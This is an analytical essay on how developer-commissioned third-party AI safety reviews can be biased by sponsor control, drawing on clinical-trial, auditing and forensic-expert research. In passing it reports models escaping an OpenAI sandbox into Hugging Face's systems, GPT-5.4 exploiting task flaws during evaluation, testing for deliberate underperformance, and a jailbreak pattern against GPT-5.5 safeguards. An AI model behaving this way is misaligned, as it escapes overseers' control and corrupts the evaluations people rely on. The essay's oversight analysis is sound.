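# Sponsor bias and scope control in commissioned third-party audits of AI developers

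## Who reviews AI developers, and who commissions the reviews

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models for dangers before release. They also let outsiders do some of the testing, read internal safety documents, or investigate after something has gone wrong. The findings of an outside review appear in a published report, or at least in a paragraph of the company's own report. Governments, customers and journalists use them to judge whether the company's safety claims are credible.

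AI developers usually commission the third-party reviews they undergo. Few laws yet require them to admit outside reviewers (Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028), so most reviews take place because the developer wanted one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe two routes in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*: the company opts in to an outside evaluation, or it commissions and pays for one. They write that the company's side controls the terms on both routes.

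### What a review examines

Most reviews assess what a model can do, particularly whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or work for long stretches without supervision. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can finish with a given reliability.

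A time-horizon estimate depends on judgment as well as measurement. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the initial estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then excluded the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task instead of doing the work, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) rightly presents this review as an example of good practice, but the decision about what to count still roughly halved the result.

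Other reviews test safeguards, the filters and monitors meant to stop misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a single prompting pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

A reviewer can also examine the company's reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks.

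Some reviews follow incidents. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (the closed computing environment meant to contain them) and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the models had behaved, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

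### One engagement, from invitation to publication

A third-party review is usually a test of a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company runs these tests.

OpenAI chooses the areas where it wants outside testing and invites organisations with expertise in them. For GPT-5, these areas included long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking.

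The reviewer then signs a contract that includes a non-disclosure agreement and terms on what it may later publish. OpenAI offers every reviewer compensation, as money or as credit for using its models, and some decline it. The company says that no payment depends on the result. Outsiders seldom see such contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and reviewers almost always negotiate them privately and from scratch.

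The company then gives the reviewer access, typically to an early version of the model through an API, which lets the reviewer's software send prompts and collect answers but doesn't show the model's inner workings. For questions that require more, OpenAI has also provided some of its own test results, a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, or the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works toward an answer. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing and which company developed it, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

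Reviewers usually have a few weeks at most to test a model, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. They run their own tasks, read samples of what the model did and look for reasons to distrust the scores. During testing, the company may update the model, which invalidates earlier results, or limit queries so tightly that some tests never finish.

The reviewer sends a draft to OpenAI, which checks it for confidential material and factual errors and must approve it before the reviewer can publish. This stage can improve a report. In the Hugging Face investigation, the reviewers wanted to address limitations in early drafts, and Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI agreed to two extra visits, which turned two planned days into six. OpenAI has also asked outsiders to criticise its own risk testing for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It changed some of its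 methods in response and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

Publication is the last step. The developer summarises the outside work in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and the reviewer may publish a longer report. Practice varies a good deal. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing without naming the tester.

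### Internal, second-party and third-party review

In an internal or first-party review, a company reviews itself. Sources use different terms for other kinds of review, and these differences matter when judging how independent a "third-party" report is.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) sets out the older convention, in which a second party is someone on the other side of a contract. A public agency that checks a product it is buying, or hires someone to check it, carries out a second-party audit. A third party is an ostensibly independent body hired specifically to do the audit, so an auditor paid by the developer can still be a third party.

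*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) instead defines a second-party audit as one that the company commissions from an outside contractor, and counts only people with no contract with the company as third parties. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the same test, so it classes the big accounting and consulting firms as second parties when a developer hires them, and journalists, regulators and civil society groups as third parties.

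Most of the field is classified differently depending on which definition is used. A nonprofit that tests an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement is a third party by the first definition but a second party by the second, stricter one, even if it takes no fee. An academic who probes a public chatbot without asking permission is a third party by the stricter definition, though *Outsider Oversight* notes that such work is by convention not considered an audit. The same ambiguity affects the "independent" audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. *Auditing Recommender Systems* classes them as second-party because the platforms commission and pay for them.

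AI companies use "third party" loosely, to mean any outside body, hired or not. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, even counts outsiders who supply extra expertise or capacity to the company's own testing team. It calls this supplementation, and distinguishes it from confirmation (checking the developer's work) and robustness (testing the same claim by a different method). Supplementation may be useful, but it is closer to contract labour than to scrutiny of the developer.

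### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a single test or measurement, such as a score on a set of virology questions. OpenAI's 2026 glossary distinguishes it from an assessment, a broader judgment that may also draw on documents and interviews. An audit goes further and checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, with enough access to reach a conclusion others can rely on. Even if a model scores low on every dangerous-capability test, its developer may be breaking promises in its safety framework, and evaluating the model would not reveal that.

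People outside the field tend to confuse audits with other evaluations, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) observes that writers on algorithms use "audit" for many different kinds of evaluation. METR corrected the record about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, done while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, by stating that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything." Its reasons are a fair checklist of what an audit needs. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. In OpenAI's case, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version.

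METR's later work comes closer to a full audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information and relevant standards to check against, does not yet exist for frontier AI. But they count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

### The reviewers

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI.

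- METR measures how much AI agents can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. METR's *Updates* for 2026 include tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and trials of the internal monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Apollo Research tests for deception, including whether a model deliberately underperforms when a high score might block its release.
- SecureBio assesses biological risks and runs the Virology Capabilities Test.
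- Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy, and has worked beside METR inside OpenAI.
- The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and tests models before release, with some of the deepest access any outsider has had.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, does similar testing with far fewer resources.
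- Commercial firms include Irregular, which tests hacking ability, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which attack safeguards. Accenture, the consulting group, is building an evaluation practice in partnership with Anthropic.

Some of these bodies have begun to work as embedded evaluators, placing staff inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting such evaluators.

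### Five powers

A developer that arranges its own review usually holds five powers over it.

1. It chooses the reviewer, and it can choose to have none.
2. It pays, or offers to. Where a reviewer refuses a fee, the developer may still supply free use of its models, as several have done for METR.
3. It sets the scope: which model, which risks, which dates, which methods. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as normal for developers to decide when to bring outsiders in and how deeply.
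4. It grants access to models, data and staff, and can grant less than the reviewer asked for.
5. It controls publication. It may hold a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the report, or a veto right, which lets it stop the report altogether.

Developers do not always have all five forms of control. Government institutes are publicly funded, for example, and METR relies on donations. But cases where developers have all five are not new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier studies of "external" algorithm audits in which the developer had chosen and paid the assessor, defined the scope and, in some cases, kept the power to veto negative results. Kalkar and colleagues add that frontier companies also largely control how results are interpreted. The account of a review in a system card is the developer's own summary.

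Developers have legitimate reasons for wanting some of these powers. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and the details of a biological weapons test could help someone who wants to do harm. But a clause written to protect a secret can also keep an embarrassing result out of the report, and outsiders can't tell which of the two was left out. People read outside reports because they don't want to rely on the company's word. If the company chose the author, set the questions and approved the text, readers are still relying on its word for part of the report, and they usually can't tell which part.

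### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. A reviewer is independent in fact when only the evidence influences its judgment, and independent in appearance when it has no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt that judgment.

A reviewer can be independent without appearing to be, and the reverse is also true. An evaluator whose sister works for the developer may report exactly what the tests showed, but a reader who learns about the sister has good reason to wonder whether the report is biased. A reviewer that receives no fee, owns no shares and has no relatives at the company may appear independent, yet soften a sentence in its report because it hopes to test the next model too.

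Organizations outside accounting draw a similar distinction between actual and perceived independence. The Open Government Partnership's *IRM Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023), which covers people who assess governments' promises of openness, bases the credibility of their work on independence "both substantive and perceived." UKRI's *Conflicts of interest*, written for people who judge applications to the UK's public research funder, defines a conflict as a situation in which another role or relationship impairs, could impair, or is seen to impair someone's judgment.

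Policing the appearance of bias is practical because outsiders can check records of fees, contracts and family ties, but cannot see a reviewer's thinking. METR therefore undertakes to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict of interest it has not been able to remove. When a developer chooses its reviewer, pays it and approves its text, an informed outsider has grounds for doubt, even if the arrangement never affected the reviewer's judgment.

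## Sponsor bias: how a paying client can change a finding

Sponsor bias is a systematic tendency for published findings to favour whoever commissioned or paid for the work. Any reviewer can make a mistake that helps a developer, but under sponsor bias most of the mistakes do. Because the bias is a property of the published reports as a whole, it can arise even when every reviewer honestly reports what the tests showed.

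### Five routes

A client can pick a reviewer whose existing views favour it. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with antiarrhythmic drugs. Doctors once widely prescribed these drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats, to prevent heart attacks. A group of cardiologists around Harvard tested them by counting deaths, which took years, while others, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Manufacturers funded the second group, whose members published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels. Counting irregular heartbeats became the default method even among researchers without industry money. A large randomised trial then showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death, and estimates of how many people they killed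 start in the tens of thousands.

Morganroth had held the same views before the companies got involved. To rule out unconscious changes of mind caused by money, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers who update their beliefs on the evidence and ignore who funds them. Each simulated researcher uses a slightly different method, which makes a treatment look better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra experiments by those whose methods make its inferior drug look better, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. Grants from a neutral funder made things worse if they went to the most productive researchers, because industry money had helped to make them productive.

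When a client selects lenient reviewers, their leniency shows in work they did before they were hired. Assigning reviewers at random would remove this selection effect.

The allegiance effect, unlike selection, is a shift in a reviewer's judgment after one side has retained them. A researcher can test for it by giving two comparable groups of experts the same material and telling each group that a different side is paying. Selection can't explain a gap between the groups' judgments, and an experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists found such a gap.

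A reviewer may also favor a client in the hope of more work. Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast for antiarrhythmic drugs, lost his industry contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously. His colleagues could infer that rigorous testing might lose them work too. Brundage and colleagues see a similar pressure on AI reviewers, who need cooperative relations with developers to get access to the next model. If the hope of future work or access causes the bias, it should grow with the share of a reviewer's income or access that depends on one client, and it should fade when the client cannot hire the reviewer again, whereas an allegiance effect would persist even in a one-off job.

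The design of the work can also bias a finding. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of itself. Even if run flawlessly, such a trial would not reveal that a competitor's drug works better. A different, equally reasonable test will expose the problem, but repeating the same test will not, because it will give the same answer.

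Finally, the client may leave unfavourable reports unpublished. One can check for this by gathering every review the client commissioned, including the unpublished ones, and seeing whether the findings as a whole still favour the client.

Few of these routes require anyone to lie. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists*, a post on a legal blog, distinguishes the "hired gun" from the expert who unconsciously tries to be a good member of the team and the outlier whose sincere views happen to suit the client. Only the hired gun is dishonest. Reviewers who hope for repeat work may deliberately soften their findings, or they may just get into the habit of giving the client the benefit of the doubt. A client that buries a bad report misleads the public, but the reviewer who wrote it may have done everything right and signed a contract that forbids speaking about it. Vetting reviewers for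 integrity would therefore catch only a small part of sponsor bias.

### Opinion shopping and the value of a published pass

Opinion shopping means choosing reviewers, replacing them or hiring several to get a favourable conclusion. The client often picks a reviewer who is likely to agree and says nothing about the others. The term comes from accounting, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission defined it in 1988 as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that helps a company meet its reporting goals, even though the treatment might make its accounts less reliable.

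*Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) concludes from auditor switches that they do, and explains why matters of judgment make shopping easy. Two competent auditors can honestly disagree about an estimate, which gives a manager a respectable reason to seek a second opinion. The new auditor also knows less about the company, and so may be fooled where the old one objected. AI reviews also involve plenty of judgment, which leaves room for the same kind of shopping. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved once its staff had decided which successes to count.

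An example shows how much this can mislead a reader. Suppose there are 1,000 safe AI systems and 1,000 unsafe ones, and an honest review passes 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. If each developer commissions one review and publishes the result either way, 900 safe systems and 200 unsafe ones will have a published pass. A system with a published pass therefore has a 900 in 1,100 chance of being safe, or 82%.

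Now suppose each developer can commission up to three independent reviews, stop at the first pass and publish only that one. A safe system fails all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 999 of the 1,000 safe systems get a pass. An unsafe system fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so 488 of the 1,000 unsafe systems also get a pass. The chance that a system with a published pass is safe falls to 999 out of 1,487, about 67%.

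Suppose instead that each developer commissions one review and publishes it whatever the result, but the allegiance effect raises the pass rate of unsafe systems from 20% to 40%. Then 900 safe and 400 unsafe systems pass, so 69% of the systems that pass are safe.

| Arrangement | Safe systems with a published pass | Unsafe systems with a published pass | Chance that a passed system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
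| One honest review | 900 | 200 | 82% |
| Up to three reviews, first pass published | 999 | 488 | 67% |
| One review with an allegiance effect | 900 | 400 | 69% |
| Up to three reviews with an allegiance effect | 999 | 784 | 56% |

The two problems do similar damage but need different remedies. Shopping depends on the developer hiding how many reviews it commissioned. The right figure is still 82% if the published pass came from the first review, but it is 36% if the pass came from the second and 7% if it came from the third. A complete public list of commissioned reviews would let readers tell which figure applies, and so would undo the harm from shopping. It would do nothing about allegiance, because in that case the developer hid nothing.

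The example assumes that developers of safe and unsafe systems shop equally, that extra reviews cost them nothing, that allegiance does not change the pass rate of safe systems, and that readers know which arrangement produced a report. In practice, readers may mistake a shopped report for a single honest review, remain 82% confident, and be overconfident by 15 percentage points.

The weakest assumption is that the three reviews are independent. If the three reviewers always agreed, the second and third would add nothing and the figure would stay at 82%. Developers can similarly test many versions of a model privately on a public leaderboard and reveal only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used simulations to show that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one this way. Meta tried 27 versions before one Llama 4 release, according to Yang and Chen (2026) in *How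 Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Yang and Chen calculate that 27 of them call for the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent attempts, depending on how alike they are. Reviewers who all run the same standard tests are probably alike too, so a developer shopping for a favorable review would do better to pick reviewers whose methods differ.

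### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsors get more favourable results. Companies fund most clinical trials, most published reports name the funder, and hundreds of studies have compared the results. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues last updated it in 2017, pooling 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind these papers at more than 8,000.

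Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often than other studies (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often (risk ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), though Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the second figure as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, too few to support a conclusion.

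They then found that worse methods did not explain the gap. The two groups of studies were about equally good at assigning patients to treatments, concealing the assignments, following patients up, and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. The industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed the problem. But the industry studies' conclusions matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83), which suggests that some of the bias enters when someone writes the summary. Lisa Bero, a co-author, said in a statement from the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated tool for catching biases of this kind.

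The weakness of the Cochrane comparison is that the two groups of studies differ in more than their funding. Companies may, for example, back better drugs. To reduce such differences, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies that compared trials of the same treatments, 2,725 trials in all. Overall, they found no clear difference in estimated effects between commercially funded trials and the rest. Studies that looked at funding alone showed no exaggeration, while those that looked at the risk of funder influence on a trial showed an average exaggeration of 12%. They had planned to analyze the two groups separately, but they want others to confirm the result.

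If this finding holds up, the money matters less than the control that comes with it. That is bad news for AI reviews, where the developer often has the control even if the reviewer takes no fee. But the finding may not hold up. Several of the same researchers helped assemble a larger database of 4,936 trials, and *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reports a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of it. In that analysis, commercially funded trials exaggerated intervention effects by around 10%.

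*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials in which different funders tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded and in one of the three that others funded. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved.

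Oostrom then tried to identify which route was responsible. Measurable features of the trials, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained about 4% of the effect, with a wide margin of error. Unpublished trials explained far more. Adding estimates for them shrank the effect by between half and nine-tenths, depending on how many Oostrom assumed there were. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, though other rules and habits were changing at the same time. For these drugs, most of the bias seems to come from trials going unpublished. The comparison holds the competing drug fixed, so it leaves out any bias from the choice of competitor. Oostrom found separately that companies tend to choose weaker ones.

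*Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) questions whether there is a bias. It argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism, that industry influence doesn't meet Cochrane's own definition of a bias, and that critics should stop treating private money as inherently corrupting. The paper is right to warn against judging a single study by its funder. But Oostrom's work does identify a mechanism, which operates outside the individual trial, so checks on individual trials miss it.

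### From payment to bias, and the reputation objection

The case for expecting sponsor bias in AI reviews has five premises.

1. The developer prefers a favourable finding.
2. The developer decides who gets the next engagement, along with the fee or the access that goes with it.
3. The reviewer wants the next engagement.
4. The work leaves room for judgment, so a reviewer can lean without writing anything provably false.
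5. No other pressure is strong enough to cancel the lean.

If all five premises hold, published findings will tend to favour developers. The first is weaker than it looks, because a sensible developer wants to hear about dangers before release, though perhaps only in private. The second and third hold for most current reviews, including those by nonprofits that refuse a fee but still need access. The fourth is hard to deny.

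Some argue that reputation keeps reviewers honest, because a reviewer known for going easy on clients loses the credibility that clients pay for. Credit rating agencies, which companies pay to grade their bonds, used this defence after the 2008 financial crisis. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested it in a mathematical model. In the model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. Consistent with the model, the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose in the years before the crisis.

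Reputation also keeps reviewers honest only if readers can tell when a review was wrong. Investors eventually learn that a bond rating was wrong if the bond defaults, but readers of an AI safety review may never find out. If a reviewer wrongly clears a system that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in its first year, there is a 99% chance that the year passes without one and the bad review looks the same as a good one. Even if something goes wrong, confidentiality terms may keep outsiders from learning what the reviewer saw and chose to leave out. Because the developer knows more about the reviewer's conduct than the public does, a reviewer may win the next contract by being known as easy to work with.

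The more a review depends on private access, the less the reviewer's concern for reputation protects readers. Once a model is on sale, anyone with the skill can rerun many of its capability tests, so a reviewer who had badly understated a result would risk embarrassment within weeks. Outsiders can't repeat an interview with the developer's staff or check a judgment that the developer's internal safeguards are adequate.

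## The allegiance effect: experiments on experts retained by one side

The best evidence that being hired can change an expert's judgment comes from American hearings on sex offenders. Some states can confine an offender indefinitely after his prison sentence ends if a court finds him likely to offend again. Each side brings its own psychologist, and the two often score the same man on the same standard instruments. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether the scores depend on which side hired the psychologist.

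### One set of files, two clients

The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in exchange for a day of paid scoring a few weeks later. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states took the training and 108 came back to do the scoring. Each earned $400 for the day and believed the work was part of a large consultation on live cases.

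The experts all scored the same offenders, up to four each, from old case files. The files held court and prison records, witness statements, earlier psychological evaluations and an invented interview transcript, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence.

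The groups differed only in their 15-minute meeting with a lawyer. He told the defence group that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending." He posed as a prosecutor for the other group and told them that the men his office took to trial were more dangerous than most. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog account of the study, adds that he hinted at future work in both roles. Four participants realised they were being deceived, and the researchers discarded their scores.

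### How far the scores moved

The experts used two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and many require personal judgment, such as whether the offender is glib or superficially charming. A total of 30 or more conventionally marks someone as a psychopath. The Static-99R, which predicts sexual reoffending, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions.

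The study reports the gap between the two groups as *d*, the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread within a group). This makes gaps on a 40-point scale comparable with gaps on a 12-point one. If *d* is 0, a randomly chosen prosecution expert has a 50% chance of scoring an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert. At 0.85, the largest effect in the study, the chance is about 73%, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

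On the PCL-R, prosecution experts scored each of the three main offenders about 3 points higher on average than defence experts did. The researchers included a fourth offender, who had very few psychopathic traits, to see whether scores near the bottom of the scale would leave less room for bias. The two sides' scores for him showed no clear difference. Prosecution experts also tended to give higher scores on the Static-99R, but the difference was smaller. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the range of effect sizes (*d*) for each instrument.

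| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 40 | 12 |
| Effect size (*d*) | 0.55 to 0.85 in the three main cases | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that a prosecution expert outscores a defence expert | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |
| Cases with a statistically significant gap | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Pairs with the prosecution expert far higher | 29% | 18% to 20% |

For the last row, the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert and counted the pairs whose scores differed by more than two standard errors of measurement, or over 6 points on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs.

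That comparison exaggerates the bias because it assumes that these experts agreed as closely as experts do in research settings, and they did not. In one case the prosecution group's scores ran from about 12 to 35 and the defence group's from about 17 to 34. An average gap of 3 points with a *d* of around 0.75 implies a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much scatter, roughly 15% of pairs would show a gap of over 6 points in the expected direction even if nobody were biased. Believing they worked for one side therefore roughly doubled the number of such pairs, which is still a large effect.

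A single score cannot show the bias, because two experts on the same side typically differed by more than the 3 points that separated the sides.

Scores on the more subjective instrument shifted more, which is what one would expect if bias works through judgment calls. But the experiment used only two instruments, so it can't establish that subjectivity caused the larger shift. Experts can also favour one side when they explain a mechanically calculated score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey in which evaluators who worked for the defence preferred to report reoffending rates over 5 years, while prosecution evaluators preferred rates over 10 years and comparisons with high-risk offenders. The same score therefore sounds more alarming when a prosecution evaluator presents it. The evaluators had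 chosen their usual side, so the survey can't show that working for that side changed how they reported scores.

### Why the experiment needed random assignment

Murrie's team had already found larger gaps in real trials. Their 2008 study examined 23 Texas cases in which experts for both sides had scored the same man on the PCL-R. The state's experts gave an average of 25.9 points and the defence's experts 18.0, a difference that Short reports as *d* = 1.03. In 14 of the 23 cases, the state's expert was more than 6 points higher. Meeks, Turner and colleagues (2009) extended the comparison to two instruments for predicting sexual reoffending, and those scores also tended to favour the side that had hired the expert.

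These trials could not show that being hired had changed anyone's mind, because the lawyers had picked the experts. A defence lawyer in Texas could ask several evaluators for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most helpful one. The state used its evaluators' reports to decide which men to take to trial, so it tended to pick men whom its own evaluators had scored high. Either practice would produce a gap between the two sides' scores even if every expert was honest and never shifted their views. The Texas sample also included few evaluators, with just 11 psychologists producing all 46 scores.

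Random assignment deals with all of this because it should spread harsh and lenient scorers about equally across both sides, along with any other traits that might affect a score, including unmeasured ones. Some imbalance can remain by chance, but the significance tests account for it. The two groups in the 2013 experiment also held similar attitudes toward the laws on confining sex offenders.

Selection still matters in real cases, where it can add to the allegiance effect. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists who they would work for in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any of the three. Nobody would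 work for the prosecution but not the defence.

The allegiance effect among the experts in Texas could have been well above the experiment's 3 points. They had far more than 15 minutes of contact with the lawyers, and they interviewed the offenders separately, so they may have heard different things. Subtracting 3 points from the nearly 8 in Texas therefore doesn't show how much was due to selection.

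Random assignment does not show why the scores differed between the groups. In a single meeting, the lawyer gave each group a side, an argument and a hint of more work, so some of the difference may come from the hope of repeat business.

### Assigned roles and flat fees

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, came closer to separating the effect of the role from the effect of the money. In their main valuation experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, as the buyer of a fictional company, its seller, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. After advising the buyer or seller, each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

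The professors valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had no reason to slant their private estimates, and a wrong answer cost them money.

Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with only 56 agents split among six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In another experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the gap between the two sides persisted, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who had chatted with their clients were not significantly more biased than agents who never met them.

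People can therefore lean towards a client without hoping for anything in return, so AI reviewers who decline payment may still do so. However, the agents had spent the first part of the session openly advocating for their client and had seen the client's own valuation. A reviewer whom everyone expects to be impartial from the start may lean less.

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors, whose role is closer to an AI reviewer's. Each auditor read five cases in which a company proposed debatable accounting. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference between the two groups' own valuations was not statistically significant. The auditors had reason to guard against bias, because all had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that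 had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias."

In the earlier example of 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe AI systems, allegiance raised the pass rate of unsafe systems from 20% to 40%. A rise of 8 percentage points, like the auditors', would take it to 28%. A system with a published pass would then have a 76% chance of being safe, compared with 82% under honest review and 69% at the 40% pass rate.

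### Experts see the bias in other people

After the 2013 experiment, Murrie's team surveyed the participants. All agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought themselves relatively free of it, according to the researchers' project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. Public employees thought private practitioners were most at risk. Older clinicians suspected younger ones, and Pacific Standard reports that newcomers suspected experienced ones. The researchers had sent participants their scores to compare with others', but this did not change their minds.

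None of these theories fitted the data. The researchers found no traits that distinguished the biased experts, and a few extreme scorers did not account for the effect. Some experts probably stayed objective, but no one, including the experts themselves, could tell which ones.

Moore's agents acknowledged some bias but greatly underestimated it. In the main valuation experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the later experiment, 57% of agents bet they had come within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% had done so.

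A reviewer's sincere statement that a client did not influence the findings is therefore weak evidence. People can't correct for a bias they don't notice, yet *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes that forensic evaluators tend to believe they can correct for bias by willpower and introspection.

### Later experiments, including failures

Later studies have found the effect less reliably. In a study published in 2016, Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter gave 100 experts on witness suggestibility a police interview with a girl of about five in a simulated abuse case. When the interviewer had asked badly leading questions, experts on both sides concentrated on the flaws. Experts favoured the side that had approached them only when the interview was reasonably sound, and then only in the points they planned to raise in testimony. Their ratings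 of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality did not depend on which side had approached them. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, has a title that reverses the finding about interview quality.

Two European teams then ran experiments in which participants assessed a witness's statement after reading a letter from the prosecution or the defence. The first team found an allegiance effect, but the second, using the same materials, did not (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*).

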